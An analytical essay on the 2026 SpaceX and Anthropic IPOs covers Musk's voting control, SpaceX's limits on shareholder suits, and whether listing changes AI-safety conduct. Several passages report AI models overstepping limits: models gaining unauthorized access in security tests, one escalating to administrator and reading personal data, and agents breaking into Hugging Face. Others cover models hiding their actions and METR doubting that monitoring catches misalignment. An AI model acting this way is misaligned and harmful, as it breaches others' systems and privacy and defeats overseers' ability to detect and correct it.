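Musk's control comes mainly from his Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Before the IPO, he held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). Those percentages imply that he held about half of all the shares, including restricted shares he hasn't earned yet. He had about 82% of the votes after the IPO.

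Class B holders elect a majority of the board by themselves, as SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows. The two classes elect the other directors together. Musk can therefore choose every director now, and he could still choose most of them if he lost his overall majority but kept most of the Class B shares.

Only a vote of Class B holders can remove Elon Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, so the company's directors can't fire him. In an ordinary controlled company, the board can fire the chief executive, although the controlling shareholder may then replace the board. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*.

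Musk must therefore consent to any takeover of SpaceX, to his own removal and to nearly any change in the company's structure. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that buyers of Class A shares would have little or no say even as their economic stake grew (CII, 2026).

### What protections did SpaceX shareholders give up?

SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas lets companies limit derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues directors or officers on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. SpaceX allows these suits only from shareholders who own at least 3% of its stock, as Fortune (2026) reported in May. That is about 393 million shares, worth $53 billion at the offering price. Very few investors could meet that requirement, even as a group.

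Delaware sets no such minimum for ordinary derivative suits. A Tesla investor with nine shares challenged Musk's 2018 pay award there, and a judge canceled it in 2024, but the state's supreme court restored it in 2025.

Texas law also protects directors and officers from liability unless a claim involves fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. They might therefore owe no damages for a careless decision that cost SpaceX billions, even if an investor owned enough stock to sue.

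Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that SpaceX's bylaws require private arbitration for many other disputes and waive jury trials and class actions. The loss of class actions matters most to small investors. Someone who lost $3,000 because of a misleading statement can't sensibly pay for a complex case alone, but thousands of such investors can share the cost in a class action.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026) described SpaceX's system as close to federal securities litigation without the class action. The system keeps some formal safeguards that arbitration often lacks. Supporters of arbitration argue, with some force, that class actions mostly enrich lawyers and that current shareholders end up paying for settlements with former ones. But this criticism doesn't give small investors another practical way to recover their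 losses.

Courts may not uphold all of these limits. Cape Fear Advisors, in *The Three Layer Cake*, noted that the law on applying such forum restrictions to federal securities claims is unsettled and that the Texas Business Court is new. SpaceX investors can still complain to the SEC, which can bring its own cases.

### Musk's pay and a possible Tesla merger

Musk's pay award is tied to market value targets and a Mars colony, which gives him a reason to pursue very long-term goals. But he can already vote the award's restricted shares, so missing the targets doesn't reduce his control in the meantime. Even without these shares, he would keep a large majority of the votes.

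The Tesla merger, which was reportedly close on November 30, would test the weaker protections sooner. Musk leads both SpaceX and Tesla, so he would have interests on both sides of the negotiation, as he did when SpaceX bought xAI.

Musk could win an ordinary SpaceX shareholder vote on his own. Tesla's other shareholders would have more influence, because each Tesla share carries one vote and Musk doesn't own a majority. SpaceX could make the deal depend on a vote of shareholders other than Musk, or ask independent directors to negotiate it, but other investors can't require either step because of Musk's voting power.

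Musk owns a larger part of SpaceX than of Tesla, so he would lose money overall if SpaceX paid too much for Tesla. Tesla's shareholders may have more reason to worry about the price. For SpaceX's public shareholders, the main danger may be that Musk values the merger for the control it would give him, especially if Tesla investors received low-vote SpaceX shares. They would bear part of the cost if he pursued the merger for that reason.

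### How unusual is this?

Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* named Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Snap's Evan Spiegel as examples. In 2025, 41% of US IPOs had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades, according to figures from Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg reported. Meta is a useful comparison because its structure is fairly typical:

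| | Anthropic | SpaceX | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the general vote | Seven founders | Elon Musk | Mark Zuckerberg |
| Their votes | At least 50.1% | About 82% | About 61% |
| Their part of the stock, fully diluted | About 9% | Nearly half, with unearned shares | About 13% |
| Who chooses most directors | The trust | Musk | Zuckerberg |

Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves and don't choose most of the board. But Zuckerberg's votes come from shares he owns, so he would lose control if he sold enough of them, whereas Anthropic's founders can keep their 50.1% after giving away nearly all their stock. SpaceX's design is closer to Meta's, but it has much stronger protection against shareholder votes and lawsuits.

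### Does founder control help investors?

Supporters argue that founders need protection from investors who care mainly about the next few quarters. Starlink took years of spending before it made money, and a shareholder majority might have stopped it. Anthropic similarly argues that it can't promise to put humanity's long-term benefit first if investors can replace the board whenever profits disappoint them.

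Critics reply that the same protection covers bad decisions. An outside investor can't know whether a founder is ignoring short-term pressure or evidence of failure. In most companies, shareholders who conclude that the founder is ignoring failure can eventually replace the directors. Here they can sell their shares, which may lower the price, but a low price won't allow a hostile buyer to take over.

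Research gives both sides some support. In Ritter's data, which go back to 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock outperformed similar companies by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing. Those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This suggests investors needn't avoid a stock just because founders control it, but that control may not have caused the higher returns. Founders of the most promising companies can demand extra votes and still find buyers.

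Studies of how controlling shareholders behave are less favorable. In a 2009 paper on US dual-class companies, Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found that the more insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the stock, the more chief executives were paid and the more often companies made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. An insider with most of the votes but little of the stock bears only a small part of the cost of such decisions.

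By that measure Anthropic looks riskier than SpaceX. Its founders own about 9% of the stock on a fully diluted basis, which would fall to about 2% if they gave away 80% of their shares and the total number of shares stayed the same. Musk has much more of his own money at stake. But Anthropic's founders couldn't approve an acquisition or raise executive pay without support from directors chosen by the trust. Most companies in the study wouldn't have had that check. Musk chooses SpaceX's directors and controls or leads other companies that do business with it, so his large stake is a weaker safeguard than it first appears.

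Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that dual-class companies tended to have higher valuations than similar single-class companies around their IPOs, but that this advantage shrank as the companies aged. A founder's judgment may be most valuable while a company is young. CII recommends that unequal voting rights end within seven years of an IPO unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has set such a date.

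## Does a listing change how the companies handle AI risk?

Little evidence so far suggests that going public has made either company more or less careful. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, while it was still private. It announced a small slowdown on November 30, eleven days after its shares started trading, and the stock rose 16% that day. Neither company has yet faced the hardest test, which is making an expensive safety decision when investors are already unhappy.

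### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's warnings are probably the most alarming that any company has put in a prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in its risk factors, the section on what could go wrong for investors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," particularly if people misuse it or let it act with little supervision. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also doubted the whole insurance industry could cover the damage from a catastrophic accident.

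Mowshowitz nevertheless thought the company played down the danger. It mentions existential risk only briefly, as a concern that people inside and outside the company have raised. Amodei has been much blunter, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

The warnings about AI research are more specific. Anthropic told investors that AI could now progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Ortutay, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems. Claude also does a growing share of the company's safety research, so a flawed model could damage the work meant to catch its flaws. Newer models are better at hiding what they are doing, which would make such damage harder to notice.

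But Anthropic is also counting on AI to speed up its research. Mowshowitz thinks the company's core business plan is "closing the loop," or having AI build better AI with little human help, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is trying to achieve it, though it is also one of the main dangers the company describes.

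Anthropic warned that its safety policies could cost shareholders money too. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the regulation it campaigns for could "affect how and when we develop or release new models" or otherwise slow its growth. Anthropic added that its political activity "could subject us to heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action."

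Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial cost for a principle, although it made the decision to refuse before it had public shareholders.

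### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX's risk factors take up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus, Ortutay reported, compared with 93 of 335 for Anthropic. SpaceX's section also has to cover rockets, satellites and a social network, which leaves much less room for xAI's models. But page counts are a poor measure of how carefully a company handles risk, because a long list of warnings may only reflect legal caution.

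The prospectus also promoted Grok's score on expert-level science questions. That score measures the model's capability, and investors can't infer from it what Grok will refuse to do.

xAI described its safeguards in a risk management framework in August 2025. Before release, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second threshold is very lenient, because a model could lie in 49% of the test cases and still pass.

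Ordinary misuse may be the more immediate risk for SpaceX's shareholders. In January 2026, weeks before SpaceX bought xAI, regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations into sexualized images that Grok had made of real people without their consent. British fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum would be about $1.9 billion if the regulator counted the whole merged company, compared with about $0.3 billion for the AI business alone.

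### Will Anthropic slow down on its own?

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that progress had sped up sharply since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

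His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Six weeks later it took the same position in its prospectus, which Mowshowitz summarized as a refusal to slow frontier AI development alone. The prospectus doesn't contradict the essay, because Amodei had never offered to have Anthropic slow down alone.

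The argument for waiting is that if Anthropic stopped, its customers and researchers would move to a rival and the dangerous models would be built anyway. Amodei also noted that some agreements between competitors are legally difficult without government support. But every AI company can reason this way, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its IPO when Amodei called for it to slow down. He also reported that Elon Musk and Sam Altman responded favorably. Musk's response is the closest thing to a reply from SpaceX, but it commits the company to little while no one has to slow down first.

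Anthropic then went slightly further than its prospectus had suggested. In a second essay on November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five parts, including risk assessments, independent audits and a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also put off training its next model. According to Parekh, the delay was at least six weeks, from November to January.

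Anthropic's other voluntary measure is to wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relayed.

The mathematician Olle Häggström sharply criticized the new offer. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compared the offer to slowing down to 85 when the driver needs to stop.

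The numbers mostly support him. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

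The training delay may matter more, because six weeks is a long time for a company growing this fast. But outsiders can't easily tell whether safety was the only reason for it, and postponing one training run doesn't commit the company to doing so again.

### Does the stock market punish caution?

Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on November 30, soon after Amodei announced the delay, and they closed up about 16%. Most AI stocks also rose that day, so the announcement may have had little to do with the gain. Investors may also have thought that the delay was too short to matter, or that a new law would slow Anthropic's competitors as well. Still, the gain makes it harder to argue that any slowdown a listed company announces will hurt its share price.

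A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could afford the delay. Its run-rate revenue rose by $10 billion in October. If growth continued at that pace and a six-week delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, the company would lose about $15 billion of revenue over a year, or about 6% of the cash it had after the share sales. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during the delay.

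Quarterly results could create stronger pressure. SpaceX's shares fell nearly 13% in early trading after its first results as a listed company. Anthropic hasn't reported quarterly results since its shares began trading, so nobody knows how its managers will act when a quarter looks weak.

Research on other companies gives some reason to worry. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for a 2005 paper, and about 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found in 2017 that workers had more injuries in periods when their companies met or just beat analysts' forecasts. Safety testing is the same kind of expense, because cutting it saves money now and any harm may come much later, if at all.

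Most of those executives could lose their jobs if shareholders were unhappy. But Anthropic's founders and Musk control their companies' shareholder votes, so they can more easily delay a model or ignore shareholders who want more caution.

The share price is a particularly poor guide to the worst risks. If AI killed everyone, investors who had avoided Anthropic's stock would be no better off than those who had bought it, so even investors who think extinction is fairly likely have little reason to pay less for the shares because of it.

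### Staff wealth and compute bills

Employees and founders now see the value of their shares change every day. Each Anthropic founder still has roughly 237 million shares, so the rise in the share price from $83 to $121 was worth about $9 billion to each on paper. After giving away the 80% they have pledged, each would keep about $1.8 billion of that gain. Sums like these probably affect how people judge a risky release.

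But staff had this incentive before the listing too, and staff wealth can become a problem for a board even without a stock market listing. When OpenAI's employees threatened to quit over Altman's firing in 2023, they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the private company at about $86 billion, and his removal had put the sale in doubt. They may have had other reasons for the threat as well.

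Being able to sell stock can also make employees more independent. A safety researcher who has sold enough to live on has much less to lose by objecting to a decision or resigning. But some of the best people may leave. Shai Bernstein (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed for an IPO and withdrew it. Those that went public lost more of their skilled inventors, and the quality of their own innovation fell, although they hired new people and bought technology from outside.

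Compute contracts are probably a stronger reason to keep growing. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, which is 87% of its October run rate. Mills added that missing some payments could put the company in default on other agreements, force it to repay debt early and threaten its access to compute.

This pressure predates the listing, because Anthropic had signed nearly all of these contracts before it sold any shares to the public. The new cash reduces the pressure, as long as the company doesn't use the money to justify even larger commitments.

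A slowdown at Anthropic would also hurt SpaceX, which got about a third of its third-quarter revenue from renting compute to Anthropic. SpaceX's shareholders therefore have a financial interest in how fast Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, develops its models.

### Can shareholders' lawsuits make a company more careful?

Anyone who bought shares in an IPO can sue if the prospectus contained an important false statement or left out something investors needed to know. They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. They can recover at most roughly the offering price minus what the shares are worth when they sue, or minus the sale price if they have already sold.

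When Anthropic's shares fell to $73.85 in November, the largest possible claim over its 1.127 billion IPO shares would have been about $10 billion. At $121, an investor who still holds the stock has no loss to recover under this rule. The threat is therefore weakest when the share price is high, which may also be when a company is most tempted to take risks. Such claims pose less of a threat to SpaceX because it bans class actions.

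The easiest way for a company to avoid liability is to warn investors about every risk, because it can protect itself by admitting that a model might be dangerous without making the model safer. Such warnings offer less protection when something has already gone wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court in California let shareholders sue Alphabet for describing privacy failures as a possible risk when the company already knew about one. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

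Anthropic seems to have avoided this mistake. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. In one case, Mills reported, a model found a password, used it to become an administrator, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight. But investors learned little new from the disclosure, because NPR and others had covered such hacks over the summer.

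Lansing makes a subtler case for the law's influence. In September, Amodei publicly backed a whistleblower from his own company, and Lansing thinks he could hardly have denied the safety concerns because the SEC already had a draft prospectus confirming them. The draft may have played a part, but Anthropic had been warning about AI for years before it planned to list, so Amodei might well have backed the whistleblower without it.

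### What do regular reports miss?

Listed companies must publish accounts every quarter and report some important events within four business days, including serious cyberattacks on their own systems. The cyberattack rule wouldn't clearly apply if Claude broke into another company's computers. A California law, SB 53, is more useful for AI risk. Since January 2026, it has required large AI developers, both listed and private, to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

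An October review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, shows how much a prospectus can leave out. Anthropic had raised its assessment of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low," according to a report carried by Webull. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

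METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reasoning implies that the risk could rise as the models improve, even if Anthropic's safety work gets no worse. That is uncomfortable for anyone who bought the stock because Anthropic seemed safe. The review came out six days before the prospectus became public, so investors could read METR's conclusions but not the examples behind them.

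Anthropic deserves some credit for voluntarily letting METR see that material and publish a critical review, which no securities law required. Amodei reported in his second essay that embedded evaluators had started work. They should give outsiders a better view than quarterly reports can, but they could lose their access unless the law protects it.

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, has a more basic objection to relying on investor disclosure. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), he argued that the prospectus includes harm to other people only when it could become a cost to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills because of it.

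Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a Public Risk Statement, on the harm its products do to everyone else. It would describe who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

His general point is right, because securities law protects people who buy securities. Some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labeled toxic material for OpenAI, fit Anthropic less well because it can't reasonably report on harm from other organizations' systems. Anthropic already publishes risk reports that discuss dangers to the public, but they concentrate on catastrophes, so they don't replace the account of everyday harm that he wants.

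### Does more cash buy independence?

Before the IPO, Anthropic relied heavily on a few very large investors, including Amazon and Google. The IPO raised more than $90 billion from a much wider group, no one of whom can threaten to withhold the next round of funding. A company with this much cash can more easily refuse a backer who wants it to release a model early.

Amazon's and Google's power over Anthropic comes mainly from the chips and cloud services they supply, and buying more of those won't make Anthropic less dependent on either company. The clearest benefit of listing is that Anthropic now has less need to meet the revenue targets that Google can attach to its funding.

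The listing changes less at SpaceX. Musk controlled the company before its IPO and still does, so the IPO mainly gives him more money to pursue whatever level of caution he prefers.

### Is Anthropic a "safe AI company"?

On November 18, the day Anthropic set its offering price, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI the company itself warns about, using its safety reputation to attract investors, weakening its pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company."

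The signatories include the economics Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They also include Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster, as Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. People with such different views on AI can share a complaint about Anthropic without agreeing on what it should do instead.

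Some of the signatories also have ties to a competitor. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, has advised xAI on safety, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded it. The statement singles out Anthropic because Anthropic is the only leading developer that presents itself as a safety company. That is a fair reason to hold Anthropic to its own standard, but it doesn't mean that xAI or OpenAI is safer.

The charge of racing is the best supported, since Anthropic told investors it has to stay at the frontier. Amodei partly accepts the charge. He wrote in November that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argued that a leading company can also start a "race to the top," in which others copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that competitors also copy the race to build superintelligence. He added that Amodei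 admits a company can influence others without being in first place.

The organizers are partly right about the pledges. The February decision they cite, to drop the unilateral commitment to pause, did weaken Anthropic's policy. But Anthropic announced the change and discussed it with the press, so the statement is wrong that it acted "quietly." Competition was enough to change the policy nine months before the company had public shareholders, which matters for judging the effect of the listing.

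The lobbying charge is harder to assess. Anthropic objected to an early version of California's SB 1047, but later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It then endorsed SB 53, a weaker California bill. But Amodei now wants federal rules that let states set stricter ones, and he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. Those positions would constrain Anthropic too, though they might still help it if smaller competitors found the rules harder to meet.

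Anthropic has come closest to answering this question in Amodei's November essay. He wrote that the company had made many mistakes but had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supported the strategy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't.

Investors apparently weren't troubled. Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range on the same day the statement came out.

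### The lawsuit against frontier AI

On November 12, two days into Anthropic's roadshow, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, SpaceX's AI division, OpenAI, Google and Meta in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

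Those laws allow a court to order a company to stop an unfair practice, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of it. California's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can sometimes meet this test by showing that it spent resources responding to the practice, so the nonprofits might be able to sue. Winning would be much harder, because judges are usually reluctant to shut down an entire line of research over harm that hasn't happened yet, especially while legislators are still debating what to do.

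Even an unsuccessful suit could affect what companies tell the public. Anthropic warned investors that its statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation," and the nonprofits are now using such statements. Anthropic also complained in its prospectus that regulators can use its disclosures to demand more of it than of less transparent competitors. If courts and regulators mostly punish candor, companies will have a reason to disclose less where the law allows it.

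A listed company has less choice about which risks to disclose, because investors can sue if it leaves out a serious one. Anthropic and SpaceX must now keep describing the main dangers of their models to shareholders, while OpenAI, which is private, doesn't yet have to publish regular risk disclosures for investors.
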